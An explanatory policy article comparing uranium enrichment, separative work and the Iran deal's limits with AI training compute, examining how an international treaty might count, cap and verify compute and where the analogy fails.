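# Where the comparison between uranium enrichment and AI compute breaks down

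## How is uranium enrichment measured and limited, and how is an AI model made?

Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and releases energy. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power reactors, highly enriched uranium can form the core of a bomb, and the same machines can make both. Governments that wanted to keep another state from building nuclear weapons have therefore negotiated over its enrichment plants. The best-known result is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or Iran deal, which Iran reached in 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

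Proposals to cap the computing power used for artificial intelligence often borrow from nuclear agreements. The largest AI models are trained in data centres with thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, as they can enrichment machines. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed how inspectors have checked nuclear agreements. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking rules on large-scale AI training would shrink to ones that states have managed before in the nuclear case. How useful enrichment is as a guide depends on the details of both processes.

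### From natural uranium to weapons-grade

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons. Whitaker (2019), in *Uranium Enrichment Plant Characteristics*, a training manual for International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors, puts the mixture at 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.71 percent uranium-235. It also contains a trace of uranium-234, which the usual calculations ignore. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, with each splitting nucleus releasing neutrons that split others. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in mass.

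The plant enriches uranium in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride. Operators feed the gas into a centrifuge, a cylinder spinning at very high speed, where the heavier molecules move towards the wall and the gas near the axis becomes a little richer in uranium-235. Two streams leave the machine, one slightly enriched and one slightly depleted. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, no centrifuge can bring enough material even to reactor grade in a single step.

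Plants therefore connect centrifuges in a cascade, where each stage passes its enriched stream forward to the next and its depleted stream back to the one before. The gains multiply across stages. As an illustration, if each stage raised the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a fifth, ten stages in a row would enrich natural uranium past 4 percent uranium-235. Each centrifuge handles only a small flow of gas, so a plant also needs many side by side, and a working plant has hundreds or thousands in total.

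Operators enrich uranium to the level the customer needs. Most power reactors burn uranium at 2 to 5 percent, by Whitaker's figures, while research reactors use anything from natural uranium to more than 90 percent. The IAEA classes uranium at 20 percent or more as highly enriched. The physicist John Holdren notes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) that a uranium explosive becomes theoretically possible at about that concentration, though hardly practical, because it would take so much material. "Weapons-grade" usually means 90 percent or more. A state that can enrich uranium for power reactors already has the machinery to enrich it to weapons-grade.

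Each further increase in enrichment also takes less work. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If a perfect process removed only uranium-238, it would have to remove about 800 atoms to reach 3.67 percent uranium-235, leaving about 190. At 60 percent, only 12 atoms would remain, and reaching 90 percent would mean removing 4 more. Counting atoms is too crude to measure effort, but it shows why most of the work comes early.

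### Separative work

The exact measure is separative work, which engineers count in separative work units (SWU). Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, trace it to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 looked for a way to rate a separating machine that would not depend on what gas it happened to be working on. Dirac's solution gives every mixture a "value" per kilogram. If x is the fraction of uranium-235, the value function is

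V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards both ends, since nearly pure uranium-238 is also a sorted material. The number for any single mixture means little by itself. Separative work is the total value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(x_p) + T·V(x_t) − F·V(x_f)

Here F, P and T are the kilograms of feed (the uranium going in), product (the enriched uranium) and tails (the depleted remainder), and x_f, x_p and x_t are their uranium-235 fractions. No uranium disappears on the way, so F = P + T, and the uranium-235 has to balance too, which gives

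F / P = (x_p − x_t) / (x_f − x_t)

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, leaving 0.3 percent in the tails. By mass balance, the plant needs 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218.2 kg of feed, of which 217.2 kg ends up as tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by the corresponding mass, then subtracting the feed term from the sum of the other two, gives 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU.

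The operator chooses the tails figure. An operator with plenty of cheap uranium and few machines can leave more uranium-235 behind. At 0.4 percent tails, the same kilogram takes about 170 SWU but requires 288 kg of feed. Any estimate of how fast a state could enrich therefore depends on an assumed tails figure, stated or not.

The formula also gives the share of the 193 SWU a state has already completed when it stops partway. Making one kilogram of uranium at 3.67 percent, the ceiling in the Iran deal, takes about 4.66 SWU. Making a kilogram at 90 percent from that material uses 26.6 kg of it, which took 124 SWU to produce, or 64 percent of the total. The share is about 90 percent at 20 percent enrichment and about 98 percent at 60 percent enrichment. Published estimates are close to these. Holdren, using a target of 93 percent, finds that 71 percent of the work is done at 5 percent enrichment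 and 97 percent at 60 percent enrichment. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* puts reactor-grade uranium about two-thirds of the way to weapons-grade.

Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, gives a slightly more alarming number than Holdren. Just before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. Goldston calculates that taking all of it to 90 percent would require 564 SWU, compared with some 55,330 already used, so 99 percent of the work was done. The difference from Holdren's number is mostly due to the tails, the uranium left over from enrichment. The formula gives exactly 564 SWU if the operators stop stripping the tails once they are down to 20 percent, as a state in a hurry might well do. Stopping there yields fewer bombs. Goldston counts nine, while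 WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA has spoken of as many as ten.

This arithmetic is also why an ordinary fuel plant worries weapons experts. Barzashka and Oelrich consider a plant just large enough to supply one big power reactor, about 109,000 SWU a year. If its operators used it to make weapons material instead, in a year they could produce enough for 20 bombs starting from natural uranium, or 52 starting from reactor fuel enriched to 3.3 percent.

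### One bomb's worth, and the time to make it

Counting uranium in bombs requires a figure for how much a bomb takes. The IAEA's figure is called the significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium metal enriched to 90 percent. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading this as the minimum for a weapon. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount at which the possibility of a nuclear explosive can no longer be excluded, allowing for manufacturing losses, and uses it to decide how often inspectors must visit. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kg, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that IAEA inspectors would have to visit about twice as often if the agency adopted the 4 kg figure, so the choice of figure is partly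 a budget decision.

At 193 SWU per kilogram, one significant quantity takes about 5,360 SWU starting from natural uranium, the same figure that Barzashka and Oelrich give. Breakout time is the shortest time in which a state could do that work if it dropped all restraint. In its simplest form:

breakout time = (SWU for one significant quantity − SWU already in the stockpile) / (number of machines × SWU per machine per year)

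The Iran deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its first-generation model. If each delivers 1 SWU a year and Iran starts with only natural uranium, producing 5,360 SWU would take 5,360 / 5,060 years, or roughly 13 months.

But the deal also let Iran keep a stockpile of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67 percent. Uranium makes up only 67.6 percent of the gas's mass, so the stockpile held about 203 kg of uranium, which had already taken some 945 SWU to enrich. Subtracting this work leaves about 4,415 SWU, which gives a breakout time of ten and a half months.

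That is less than the year the deal's supporters usually claim. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, on breakout calculations, puts the time under the two limits together at more than a year. The gap closes when the calculation uses the machines' actual output. The Washington Institute, a think tank, reported in 2015 that Iran's IR-1s had been averaging between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year. At 0.75 the calculation gives 14 months, and below about 0.87 it gives more than a year. So the official figure is reasonable, but it assumes that the machines would go on performing poorly.

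Producing a full significant quantity requires about 740 kg of uranium at 3.67 percent as feed, about three and a half times what the deal allowed. (The Wisconsin Project, using different assumptions, estimates 685 kg.) A state with that much could produce a significant quantity on the same 5,060 machines in about four and a half months. If it started with enough uranium at 60 percent, it would in theory need nine days. The number of machines alone is therefore a poor guide to breakout time, and a cap on machines is much more effective when combined with caps on the stockpile and the enrichment level.

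Breakout time covers only the enrichment of the uranium. The gas must still be turned into metal and a weapon built around it, and Holdren cites respectable estimates of a month to a year for that work. Calculating breakout time also depends on outsiders knowing how many machines there are, so it leaves out any undeclared plant.

### The limits in the Iran deal

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) endorsed the Iran deal and reprints it in full. These were the main limits on enrichment:

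| What the deal limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium, in no more than 30 cascades, at the Natanz plant | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms | 15 years |
| Research | Tests with uranium on four newer centrifuge types only, with no build-up of enriched uranium | 10 years |
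| Machine production | IAEA inventory and surveillance of rotor tubes and bellows, the key moving parts of a centrifuge | 20 years |

Each limit came with rules to keep Iran from getting around it. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium only at Natanz. It could keep a further 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow, an underground site, but could not bring any uranium into the building during that time. Iran had to put its surplus centrifuges into storage under constant IAEA monitoring, and could use them only to replace broken machines of the same type, one for one, after inspectors had confirmed the breakage. For ten years it also could not try any other method of separating isotopes, such as lasers, which a cap on centrifuges would not cover.

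A running plant keeps adding to the stockpile, so Iran had to sell any enriched uranium above 300 kg abroad in exchange for natural uranium, or dilute it back to the natural level. Finished reactor fuel from Russia did not count towards the total. Fuel made in Iran could also be excluded if a technical working group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into gas. The negotiators wanted to limit material that could go straight back into a cascade.

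Under a separate timetable for research, Iran could work on its more advanced centrifuges one at a time and in small groups, and after eight and a half years it could begin testing up to 30 of each of the two most advanced types. From the end of year eight it could build up to 200 a year of each of those types, at first without rotors. By Holdren's figures, the newest Iranian centrifuges deliver 6 to 10 SWU a year, compared with 0.8 to 1 for the oldest, so a limit based only on the number of machines would have lost most of its effect within one generation of equipment.

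Monitoring extended beyond enrichment plants to centrifuge parts and uranium supplies. The IAEA was to count and number every rotor tube and bellows in Iran and monitor the equipment used to make them. For 25 years, it was also to track all the uranium ore concentrate that Iran produced or bought. A secret plant would therefore have needed both centrifuges and uranium that the IAEA was not tracking. If the agency suspected activity at an undeclared site, the deal gave Iran and the inspectors 14 days to settle the matter, a joint commission seven more days to advise, and Iran another three to comply.

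The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, before the limits were due to expire, and Iran then exceeded them one after another. Goldston notes that the IAEA lost the ability to monitor centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021, so nobody outside Iran has a reliable count of the machines built since. Iran has kept inspectors out of the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of November 2026 on another plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant to the agency the day before the bombing began, and no inspector has seen it.

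### How an AI model is made

An AI model of the kind that compute limits are meant to cover is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text or other data as numbers and outputs numbers, such as a probability for each word that might come next. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. The weights start out random, and training sets them. A program runs a batch of text through the model, compares the model's predictions with the words that came next, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes all those changes, and moves on to the next batch. After training on many trillions of words, the model predicts well, and in learning to predict it has picked up a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. The finished model is stored as a file of weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 200 billion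 weights takes up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, but there is too much of it for ordinary processors to finish in a useful time. AI chips are built to do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. A common yardstick is the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. It performs about 10^15 operations (FLOP) per second at the precision usual in training. Analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" to add up the computing power of a mixed fleet. To train a large model, the developer connects thousands of chips into a cluster. The connections matter nearly as much as the chips, because after every batch the chips must combine their results before any of them can continue.

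Training compute is the total number of operations that go into a model:

training compute = chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of its nominal speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100 percent because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data or for other chips. An H100 has a nominal speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so a cluster of 10,000 running for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent utilisation performs 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Twice as many chips could do this in half the time if utilisation stayed the same, while a single chip would need about 2,500 years. The calculation for a centrifuge plant has the same form. Goldston defines separative work as the number of machines multiplied by the running time and the separative power of each machine.

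One can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and its training data. Most current designs need roughly six operations per weight in use per token (a word or piece of a word). The run just described would train a model of 200 billion weights on about 26 trillion tokens. An outsider can therefore make a fair estimate from either the hardware and running time or the size of the model and its training data, which is part of the reason AI rules so often use a compute threshold. Baker gives the example of an agreement under which any training run with certain high-risk characteristics would need advance approval from a safety auditor. Compute above some high threshold is one possible criterion.

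After this first stage, a model is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. In the next stage, post-training, the developer trains the same weights further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Post-training can add substantial abilities, such as solving long problems step by step and operating software. It used to take a small fraction of the total compute, but developers now use far more for it. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can continue the training, not just the original developer. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights, so anyone with enough chips can train it further.

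Running the finished model is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The chips load the weights, process a question and compute the answer one token at a time, using roughly two operations per weight for each token. For the model of 200 billion weights, an answer of a thousand tokens takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP. A single H100 at its nominal speed would do that in less than half a second, though in practice several chips have to share the job because the weights do not fit into the memory of one. One answer takes tens of billions of times less computation than the training run, but millions of users can still keep a large cluster busy. Developers commonly use the same kinds of chip for inference as for training.

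## Which part of AI corresponds to which part of enrichment?

The formulas for training compute and separative work have the same form, which suggests that chips correspond to centrifuges. Much of the public argument instead compares chips to uranium. The choice affects what inspectors would have to count and what their totals would mean.

### Chips as uranium, chips as centrifuges

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) devotes an appendix to the comparison. Its main figure compares two production lines. On the nuclear line, mining yields yellowcake, a concentrated form of uranium, and enrichment turns the yellowcake into low or highly enriched uranium. On the AI line, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training uses the chips to produce a model below or above some level of capability. Chips therefore correspond to the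 uranium that goes into the enrichment plant. Both lines need large investments, end in something with safe and harmful uses, and have a numerical measure of quality, which is the level of enrichment for uranium and operations per watt for chips.

In a footnote, the same authors call the analogy inexact. A chip is the place where the processing happens, and the material it processes is data. An individual chip is therefore comparable to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The footnote stops there, but the remaining pairs follow from it:

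| Enrichment | AI | What the two share | Where they part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | AI chip | Each machine does a small part of the work at a known rate | Chips also run the finished model, while centrifuges play no part in a bomb |
| Cascade | Cluster | Connections let many machines do what none could do alone | Centrifuge stages work in sequence, chips largely at the same time |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | A site that inspectors can visit | Data centres do many other kinds of work |
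| Separative work | Training compute | Machines × speed × time | A formula links separative work to the product, but no such formula links compute to ability |
| Enriched stockpile | Weights | Both store work already done | Weights are a file, which anyone who holds it can copy |
| Feed | Data | What the machines process | Training leaves the data intact |
| Depleted tails | No partner | | |

Critics of the nuclear comparison can accept the first row. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities. But they also compare centrifuges to AI chips as finite physical inputs, one required to build a bomb and the other to build an advanced model.

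A cascade and a cluster correspond less closely. Uranium becomes more enriched with each stage of a cascade, whereas the chips in a cluster all work on one model, so none holds a more advanced product than its neighbour. But both depend on their connections. Ten thousand centrifuges without pipes between them would yield only very slightly enriched uranium, and ten thousand chips with slow links are poorly suited to a single large training run. Sastry and colleagues discuss a physical limit on chip-to-chip networking as one enforcement option. The Iran deal's cap on the number of cascades was roughly similar.

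Nothing in AI training corresponds to depleted tails, so inspectors lose a useful check. At an enrichment plant, the uranium in the feed must equal the uranium in the product plus the tails, and an inspector who weighs and samples everything entering and leaving can work out whether any is missing. Training leaves the data unchanged, so examining them will not show how many models a developer has trained on them.

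Uranium feed is also easier to track than data. The Iran deal had inspectors track uranium from the ore onwards. Sastry and colleagues observe that people can share data easily and use it without leaving less for anyone else, so a treaty could hardly track text in the same way.

Algorithms have no close counterpart in enrichment. A better algorithm can produce a more capable model from the same chips and data. A better centrifuge does separative work faster, but it doesn't reduce the amount of work required.

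### What a treaty would count

If chips are like uranium, a treaty should handle them as the IAEA handles nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues describe much of that work as accounting, which means keeping and checking records of who makes the material, where it goes, and how its owners use and dispose of it. Serial numbers, remote monitoring and inspections support the records. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could track advanced chips similarly, from the factory to the data centre.

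With uranium, such records also give an upper limit on what a state can make. One significant quantity, enough material for one bomb, takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium at 0.3 percent tails. To make a second bomb, the state needs more uranium or has to strip the tails further.

Chips set no such ceiling. A cluster that has spent 90 days on a training run can start another on day 91, and in five years it could complete about twenty such runs. Counting chips therefore means counting machines, which shows how fast a state could work. To find out how much work the state has done, inspectors would also need to know how long the chips ran and on what. To find out what it has produced, they would need to know about the weights, because an agreement that accounted for every chip could still miss a growing collection of models.

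The two versions also imply different policies for the most advanced chips. If a chip's operations per watt correspond to uranium's enrichment level, a ban on the best chips resembles the 3.67 percent enrichment ceiling in the Iran deal. That ceiling works because no amount of 3.67 percent uranium can serve as a bomb without further enrichment.

But a chip's speed is much more like a centrifuge's separative power. About ten of Iran's oldest centrifuges can do the work of one of its newest. Slower chips can replace faster ones in the same way, though they use more electricity and it takes more work to connect them. A treaty that banned only the fastest chips would make a large training run more expensive but would not limit its size. To limit the size, a treaty would have to cap total computing capacity, measured in a unit that covers chips of different speeds, as SWU covers centrifuges of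 different designs.

If chips correspond to centrifuges, a chip register would still be useful, as a counterpart to the inventory of centrifuge parts in the Iran deal. Chip manufacturing may even be easier to monitor than centrifuge manufacturing. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

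They also name two drawbacks. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at ports and borders, and many nuclear inspection techniques do not work on them. Publishing a model's weights, which has no obvious nuclear parallel, lets others skip the expensive training.

### Similarities and differences for an inspector

Baker, whose subject is verification, lists six challenges that nuclear and AI inspectors would share:

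- Much of the equipment has legitimate as well as forbidden uses.
- It involves sensitive information even when its owner complies.
- Rules may have to bind companies as well as governments.
- The agreement could be between two states or among many.
- States might see so much value in cheating that verification has to withstand a major effort to hide it.
- Verified accounts help, whether of uranium or of high-end chips.

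This list combines both versions of the comparison, since chips correspond to equipment in the first item and to uranium in the last. This barely weakens Baker's argument, because inspectors can account for machines as well as material. But it would matter if someone read a chip total as a limit on the number of models.

Baker also finds four major differences. Governments negotiated nuclear verification after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do, while some of the risks from AI were still speculative when Baker wrote in 2023. Centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and AI has no obvious equivalent. AI inspectors might have to detect some violations with limited access to code, hardware or models, and nuclear inspection offers no precedent for this. Only the fourth difference clearly favours AI inspectors,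 because the supply chain for high-end chips is much more concentrated than the supply of uranium and nuclear equipment.

Baker leaves open whether the amount of equipment needing inspection will be small enough for states to afford, and whether inspectors can do their work without seeing valuable research, as nuclear inspectors mostly can. Baker's rough calculations suggest that if the rules covered only compute-intensive development in data centres, the direct costs of inspection would be lower than or roughly similar to those states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. Protecting secrets is the harder problem, because the solution Baker has in mind, verification mechanisms built into the chips, still needed research.

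### The quarrel over selling chips to China

The best-known version of the uranium comparison in 2026 came from an argument about trade. In the April podcast episode *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned later that year. The AI company Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it was keeping from the public because of the model's skill at finding security flaws in software. Patel asked whether the United States would be in danger if China had the chips to train such a model and run millions of copies. Patel, who said he had no settled view on chip sales, was playing devil's advocate.

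Patel brought up a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea in casings made by Boeing. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". Patel then suggested that AI was like enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which "we still don't want to send" abroad. A moment later, Patel rephrased this to say that compute was like enriched uranium. "It's a lousy analogy," Huang replied. When Patel returned to uranium later, Huang answered, "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves."

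Amodei made the remark in January 2026, when the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes the first half, from an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos: "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." TechRadar quotes the rest of the sentence, which is about bragging that Boeing made the casings.

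The written version is in Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which replies to people who say that selling chips to China helps America win by spreading American technology. He compares this to selling nuclear weapons and then taking pride in their American casings. The joke is about a bad reason for making a sale, so it works whether or not a chip resembles a warhead. Amodei's case for export controls doesn't use uranium either. He argues that chips and chip-making tools are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period will very likely fall within those years.

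Huang also attacked the comparison in a talk at Stanford. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*, he said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs (graphics processors, which include its AI chips), and that he recommends them to family and friends but wouldn't recommend atomic bombs to anyone. This is a fair reply to Amodei's wording, but it doesn't answer the comparison to centrifuges. A reader commented below the article that one GPU is more like 0.001 percent of a bomb factory.

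Most of the dispute in the interview was about export policy. Huang argued that the controls gave up the world's second-largest computing market, sped up China's own chip industry and pushed Chinese developers towards Chinese hardware. Patel argued that any additional compute helps the buyer train better models, and that reaching dangerous capabilities first gives American companies time to fix their software. These arguments depend on economic and strategic evidence, not on how chips are classified. They also concern one country's lead over another, whereas a treaty would limit both countries.

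Three of the claims about the technology are relevant to a treaty. Patel's premise that countries do not export enriched uranium is wrong. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States pursues nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, in which the partners receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium. Suppliers provide the enriched uranium but withhold the centrifuges. If chips correspond to centrifuges, the equivalent policy would be to sell access to models but withhold the chips. That policy supports Patel's side of the argument better than the uranium analogy did.

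Huang's point that China can make its own chips is a reason to doubt that export controls will work for long. But Iran also made its own centrifuges, so domestic production doesn't distinguish chips from centrifuges. The deal put Iran's centrifuge production under surveillance, and an AI treaty would likewise need inspectors to watch chip factories in every participating country that had them, as well as exports.

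When Patel objected that a leading chip from the Chinese company Huawei had only a half to a third of the H200's performance, Huang replied that the Chinese "use twice as many". Huang added that a country with abundant energy could connect four or ten times as many chips if it had to. On this point, Huang's own argument supports the centrifuge version, because many slow centrifuges can likewise do the work of a few fast ones.

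### Which differences matter

Horowitz and Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium, though compute comes closest. A table by Klyman and Piliero lists ten similarities between nuclear weapons and AI, and ten features unique to AI. Such lists are easy to extend, and their length shows little about whether limiting compute would work.

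A difference matters for that purpose only if it changes what states can count, limit or verify. Some of the features in Klyman and Piliero's table do this. For example, AI is becoming much cheaper, which could leave inspectors with more developers to find. Others, such as AI's resemblance to human intelligence, may affect how much governments want a treaty but do not change the inspectors' task. Klyman and Piliero also treat the leading role of private companies as special to AI, but Baker counts company regulation as a similarity because nuclear inspections already cover many private energy firms. Huang's billion GPU owners would matter if inspectors could not tell a gamer's graphics card from the chips in a training cluster.

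## Does training compute measure progress towards danger as separative work does?

A treaty that limits separative work or training compute assumes that the total corresponds to something dangerous. For uranium it does. The number of separative work units (SWU) depends only on the masses and enrichment levels, not on the design of the plant. Gaseous diffusion, the main enrichment method before centrifuges, uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity per SWU, while modern centrifuges use 50 to 60. But a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 193 SWU with either method if the tails are the same.

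Limits on uranium can therefore last. In 2015, the Iran deal's negotiators could calculate how much separative work it would take to turn 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 percent into bomb material, and that amount will be the same in 2030. Better centrifuges could do the work sooner, which is why the deal restricted research on them, but no discovery was going to cut the work needed to reach 90 percent to a tenth.

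AI developers make discoveries of that kind regularly. The nearest thing they have to Dirac's formula is an empirical pattern: among models built in the same way, test results improve roughly with the logarithm of training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write it as

C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's estimated capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and k is the gain from additional compute. b covers everything else, chiefly the quality of the algorithms and data. It rises over time, so the same F yields a higher C each year. The formula for separative work has no such term. C is also only a summary of scores on 38 standard tests, and a high score does not necessarily mean that a model has a dangerous ability.

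### What a count of operations leaves out

Some of the looseness comes from how operations are counted. Chips can calculate with numbers of different lengths, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A developer who trained in 8-bit arithmetic might argue that each operation should count as half. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. The treaty would count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so operations on shorter numbers would still count in full.

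The draft measures the size of a cluster differently, multiplying speed by the number of bits in each number, so 16 H100s count the same in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, although they reach the FLOP limit in half the time in 8-bit. Careful drafting could fix this. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the hours they ran also has to guess how much of their capacity was used, just as outsiders had to estimate whether Iran's centrifuges were each delivering 0.75 or 1 SWU a year.

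Post-training is a harder problem for the comparison. According to a 2025 analysis in *AI software progress*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet Ho and colleagues put GPT-5 at 2.65 on their capability scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress by the leading models. By contrast, if two kilograms of uranium come from the same feed with the same tails, the one that took less separative work is always less enriched.

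Post-training can also start from a model that someone else has already trained. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, a light form of post-training, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. A state that feeds reactor-grade uranium into its centrifuges has a similar head start, but the size of that head start can be calculated exactly with the separative work formula. For existing models, the draft treaty sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, which is a guess at how much would make them dangerous.

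A developer can also use the computation later, when the model runs. "Reasoning" models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that such methods can reach frontier abilities without more training compute, and so bypass a limit on training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the leading score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Training compute for frontier models grew about fivefold a year both before and after reasoning models appeared.

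The loophole may be narrower than it looks. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of run-time computation may need a cluster big enough to be under monitoring already. Even then, the training total would understate what the model could do.

### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers call the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed ability "algorithmic progress", although better data also contribute to it. The usual estimate has been a threefold fall each year, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The study covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only the first stage of training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on it, giving the rate as roughly two to six times a year.

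Most newer estimates are higher. Ho and colleagues measured k in three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with models of several sizes trained using the same recipe, and found an average of 0.168. They used this value to work out b for other models, and among the leading ones b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving is then e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. But the result depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family gives fourfold a year and LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, while the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

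MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a more direct method on models from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff also wrote the draft treaty.) For each level of ability, it picks out the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fits a line through them. The compute needed falls sixteenfold a year on the median line and sixtyfold on a weighted average. The same post forecasts a fall of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. Lines like these are each fitted to only a handful of models, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that one of them implies an absurd 30,000-fold fall a year.

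MIRI's figure also describes catching up with abilities that someone has already reached. Followers can learn from the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. If a treaty held the leaders back, followers would have less to learn from and the rate might drop. Distillation can't explain all of the progress, though, since Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and still found a sixfold fall.

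Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular inventions by training small models with and without each one. Most inventions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate savings. The exception was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which current language models are based. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to the amounts of training compute used in 2023, they estimate that the inventions account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. For small runs, the total gain was under 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

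If this is right, no single exchange rate converts FLOP used with an old method into FLOP used with a new one. Gundlach and colleagues write the efficiency gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one does with C. The gain also depends on which old method is the baseline. In their example of a series of ever larger models with one modern improvement, efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

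The extrapolation is the weak point, because the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP while the conclusions extend to 10^23, as Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI post in February 2026, observes. The experiments also leave out post-training and rely on other people's estimates for data, which may account for most of the improvement. An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compared model recipes and training texts from 2019 with those of 2025, and most of the improvement came from the texts. The authors call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. But if data accounts for even a large share of the improvement, that would be awkward for a treaty, because inspectors would have to control how people clean and select text as well as how they design models.

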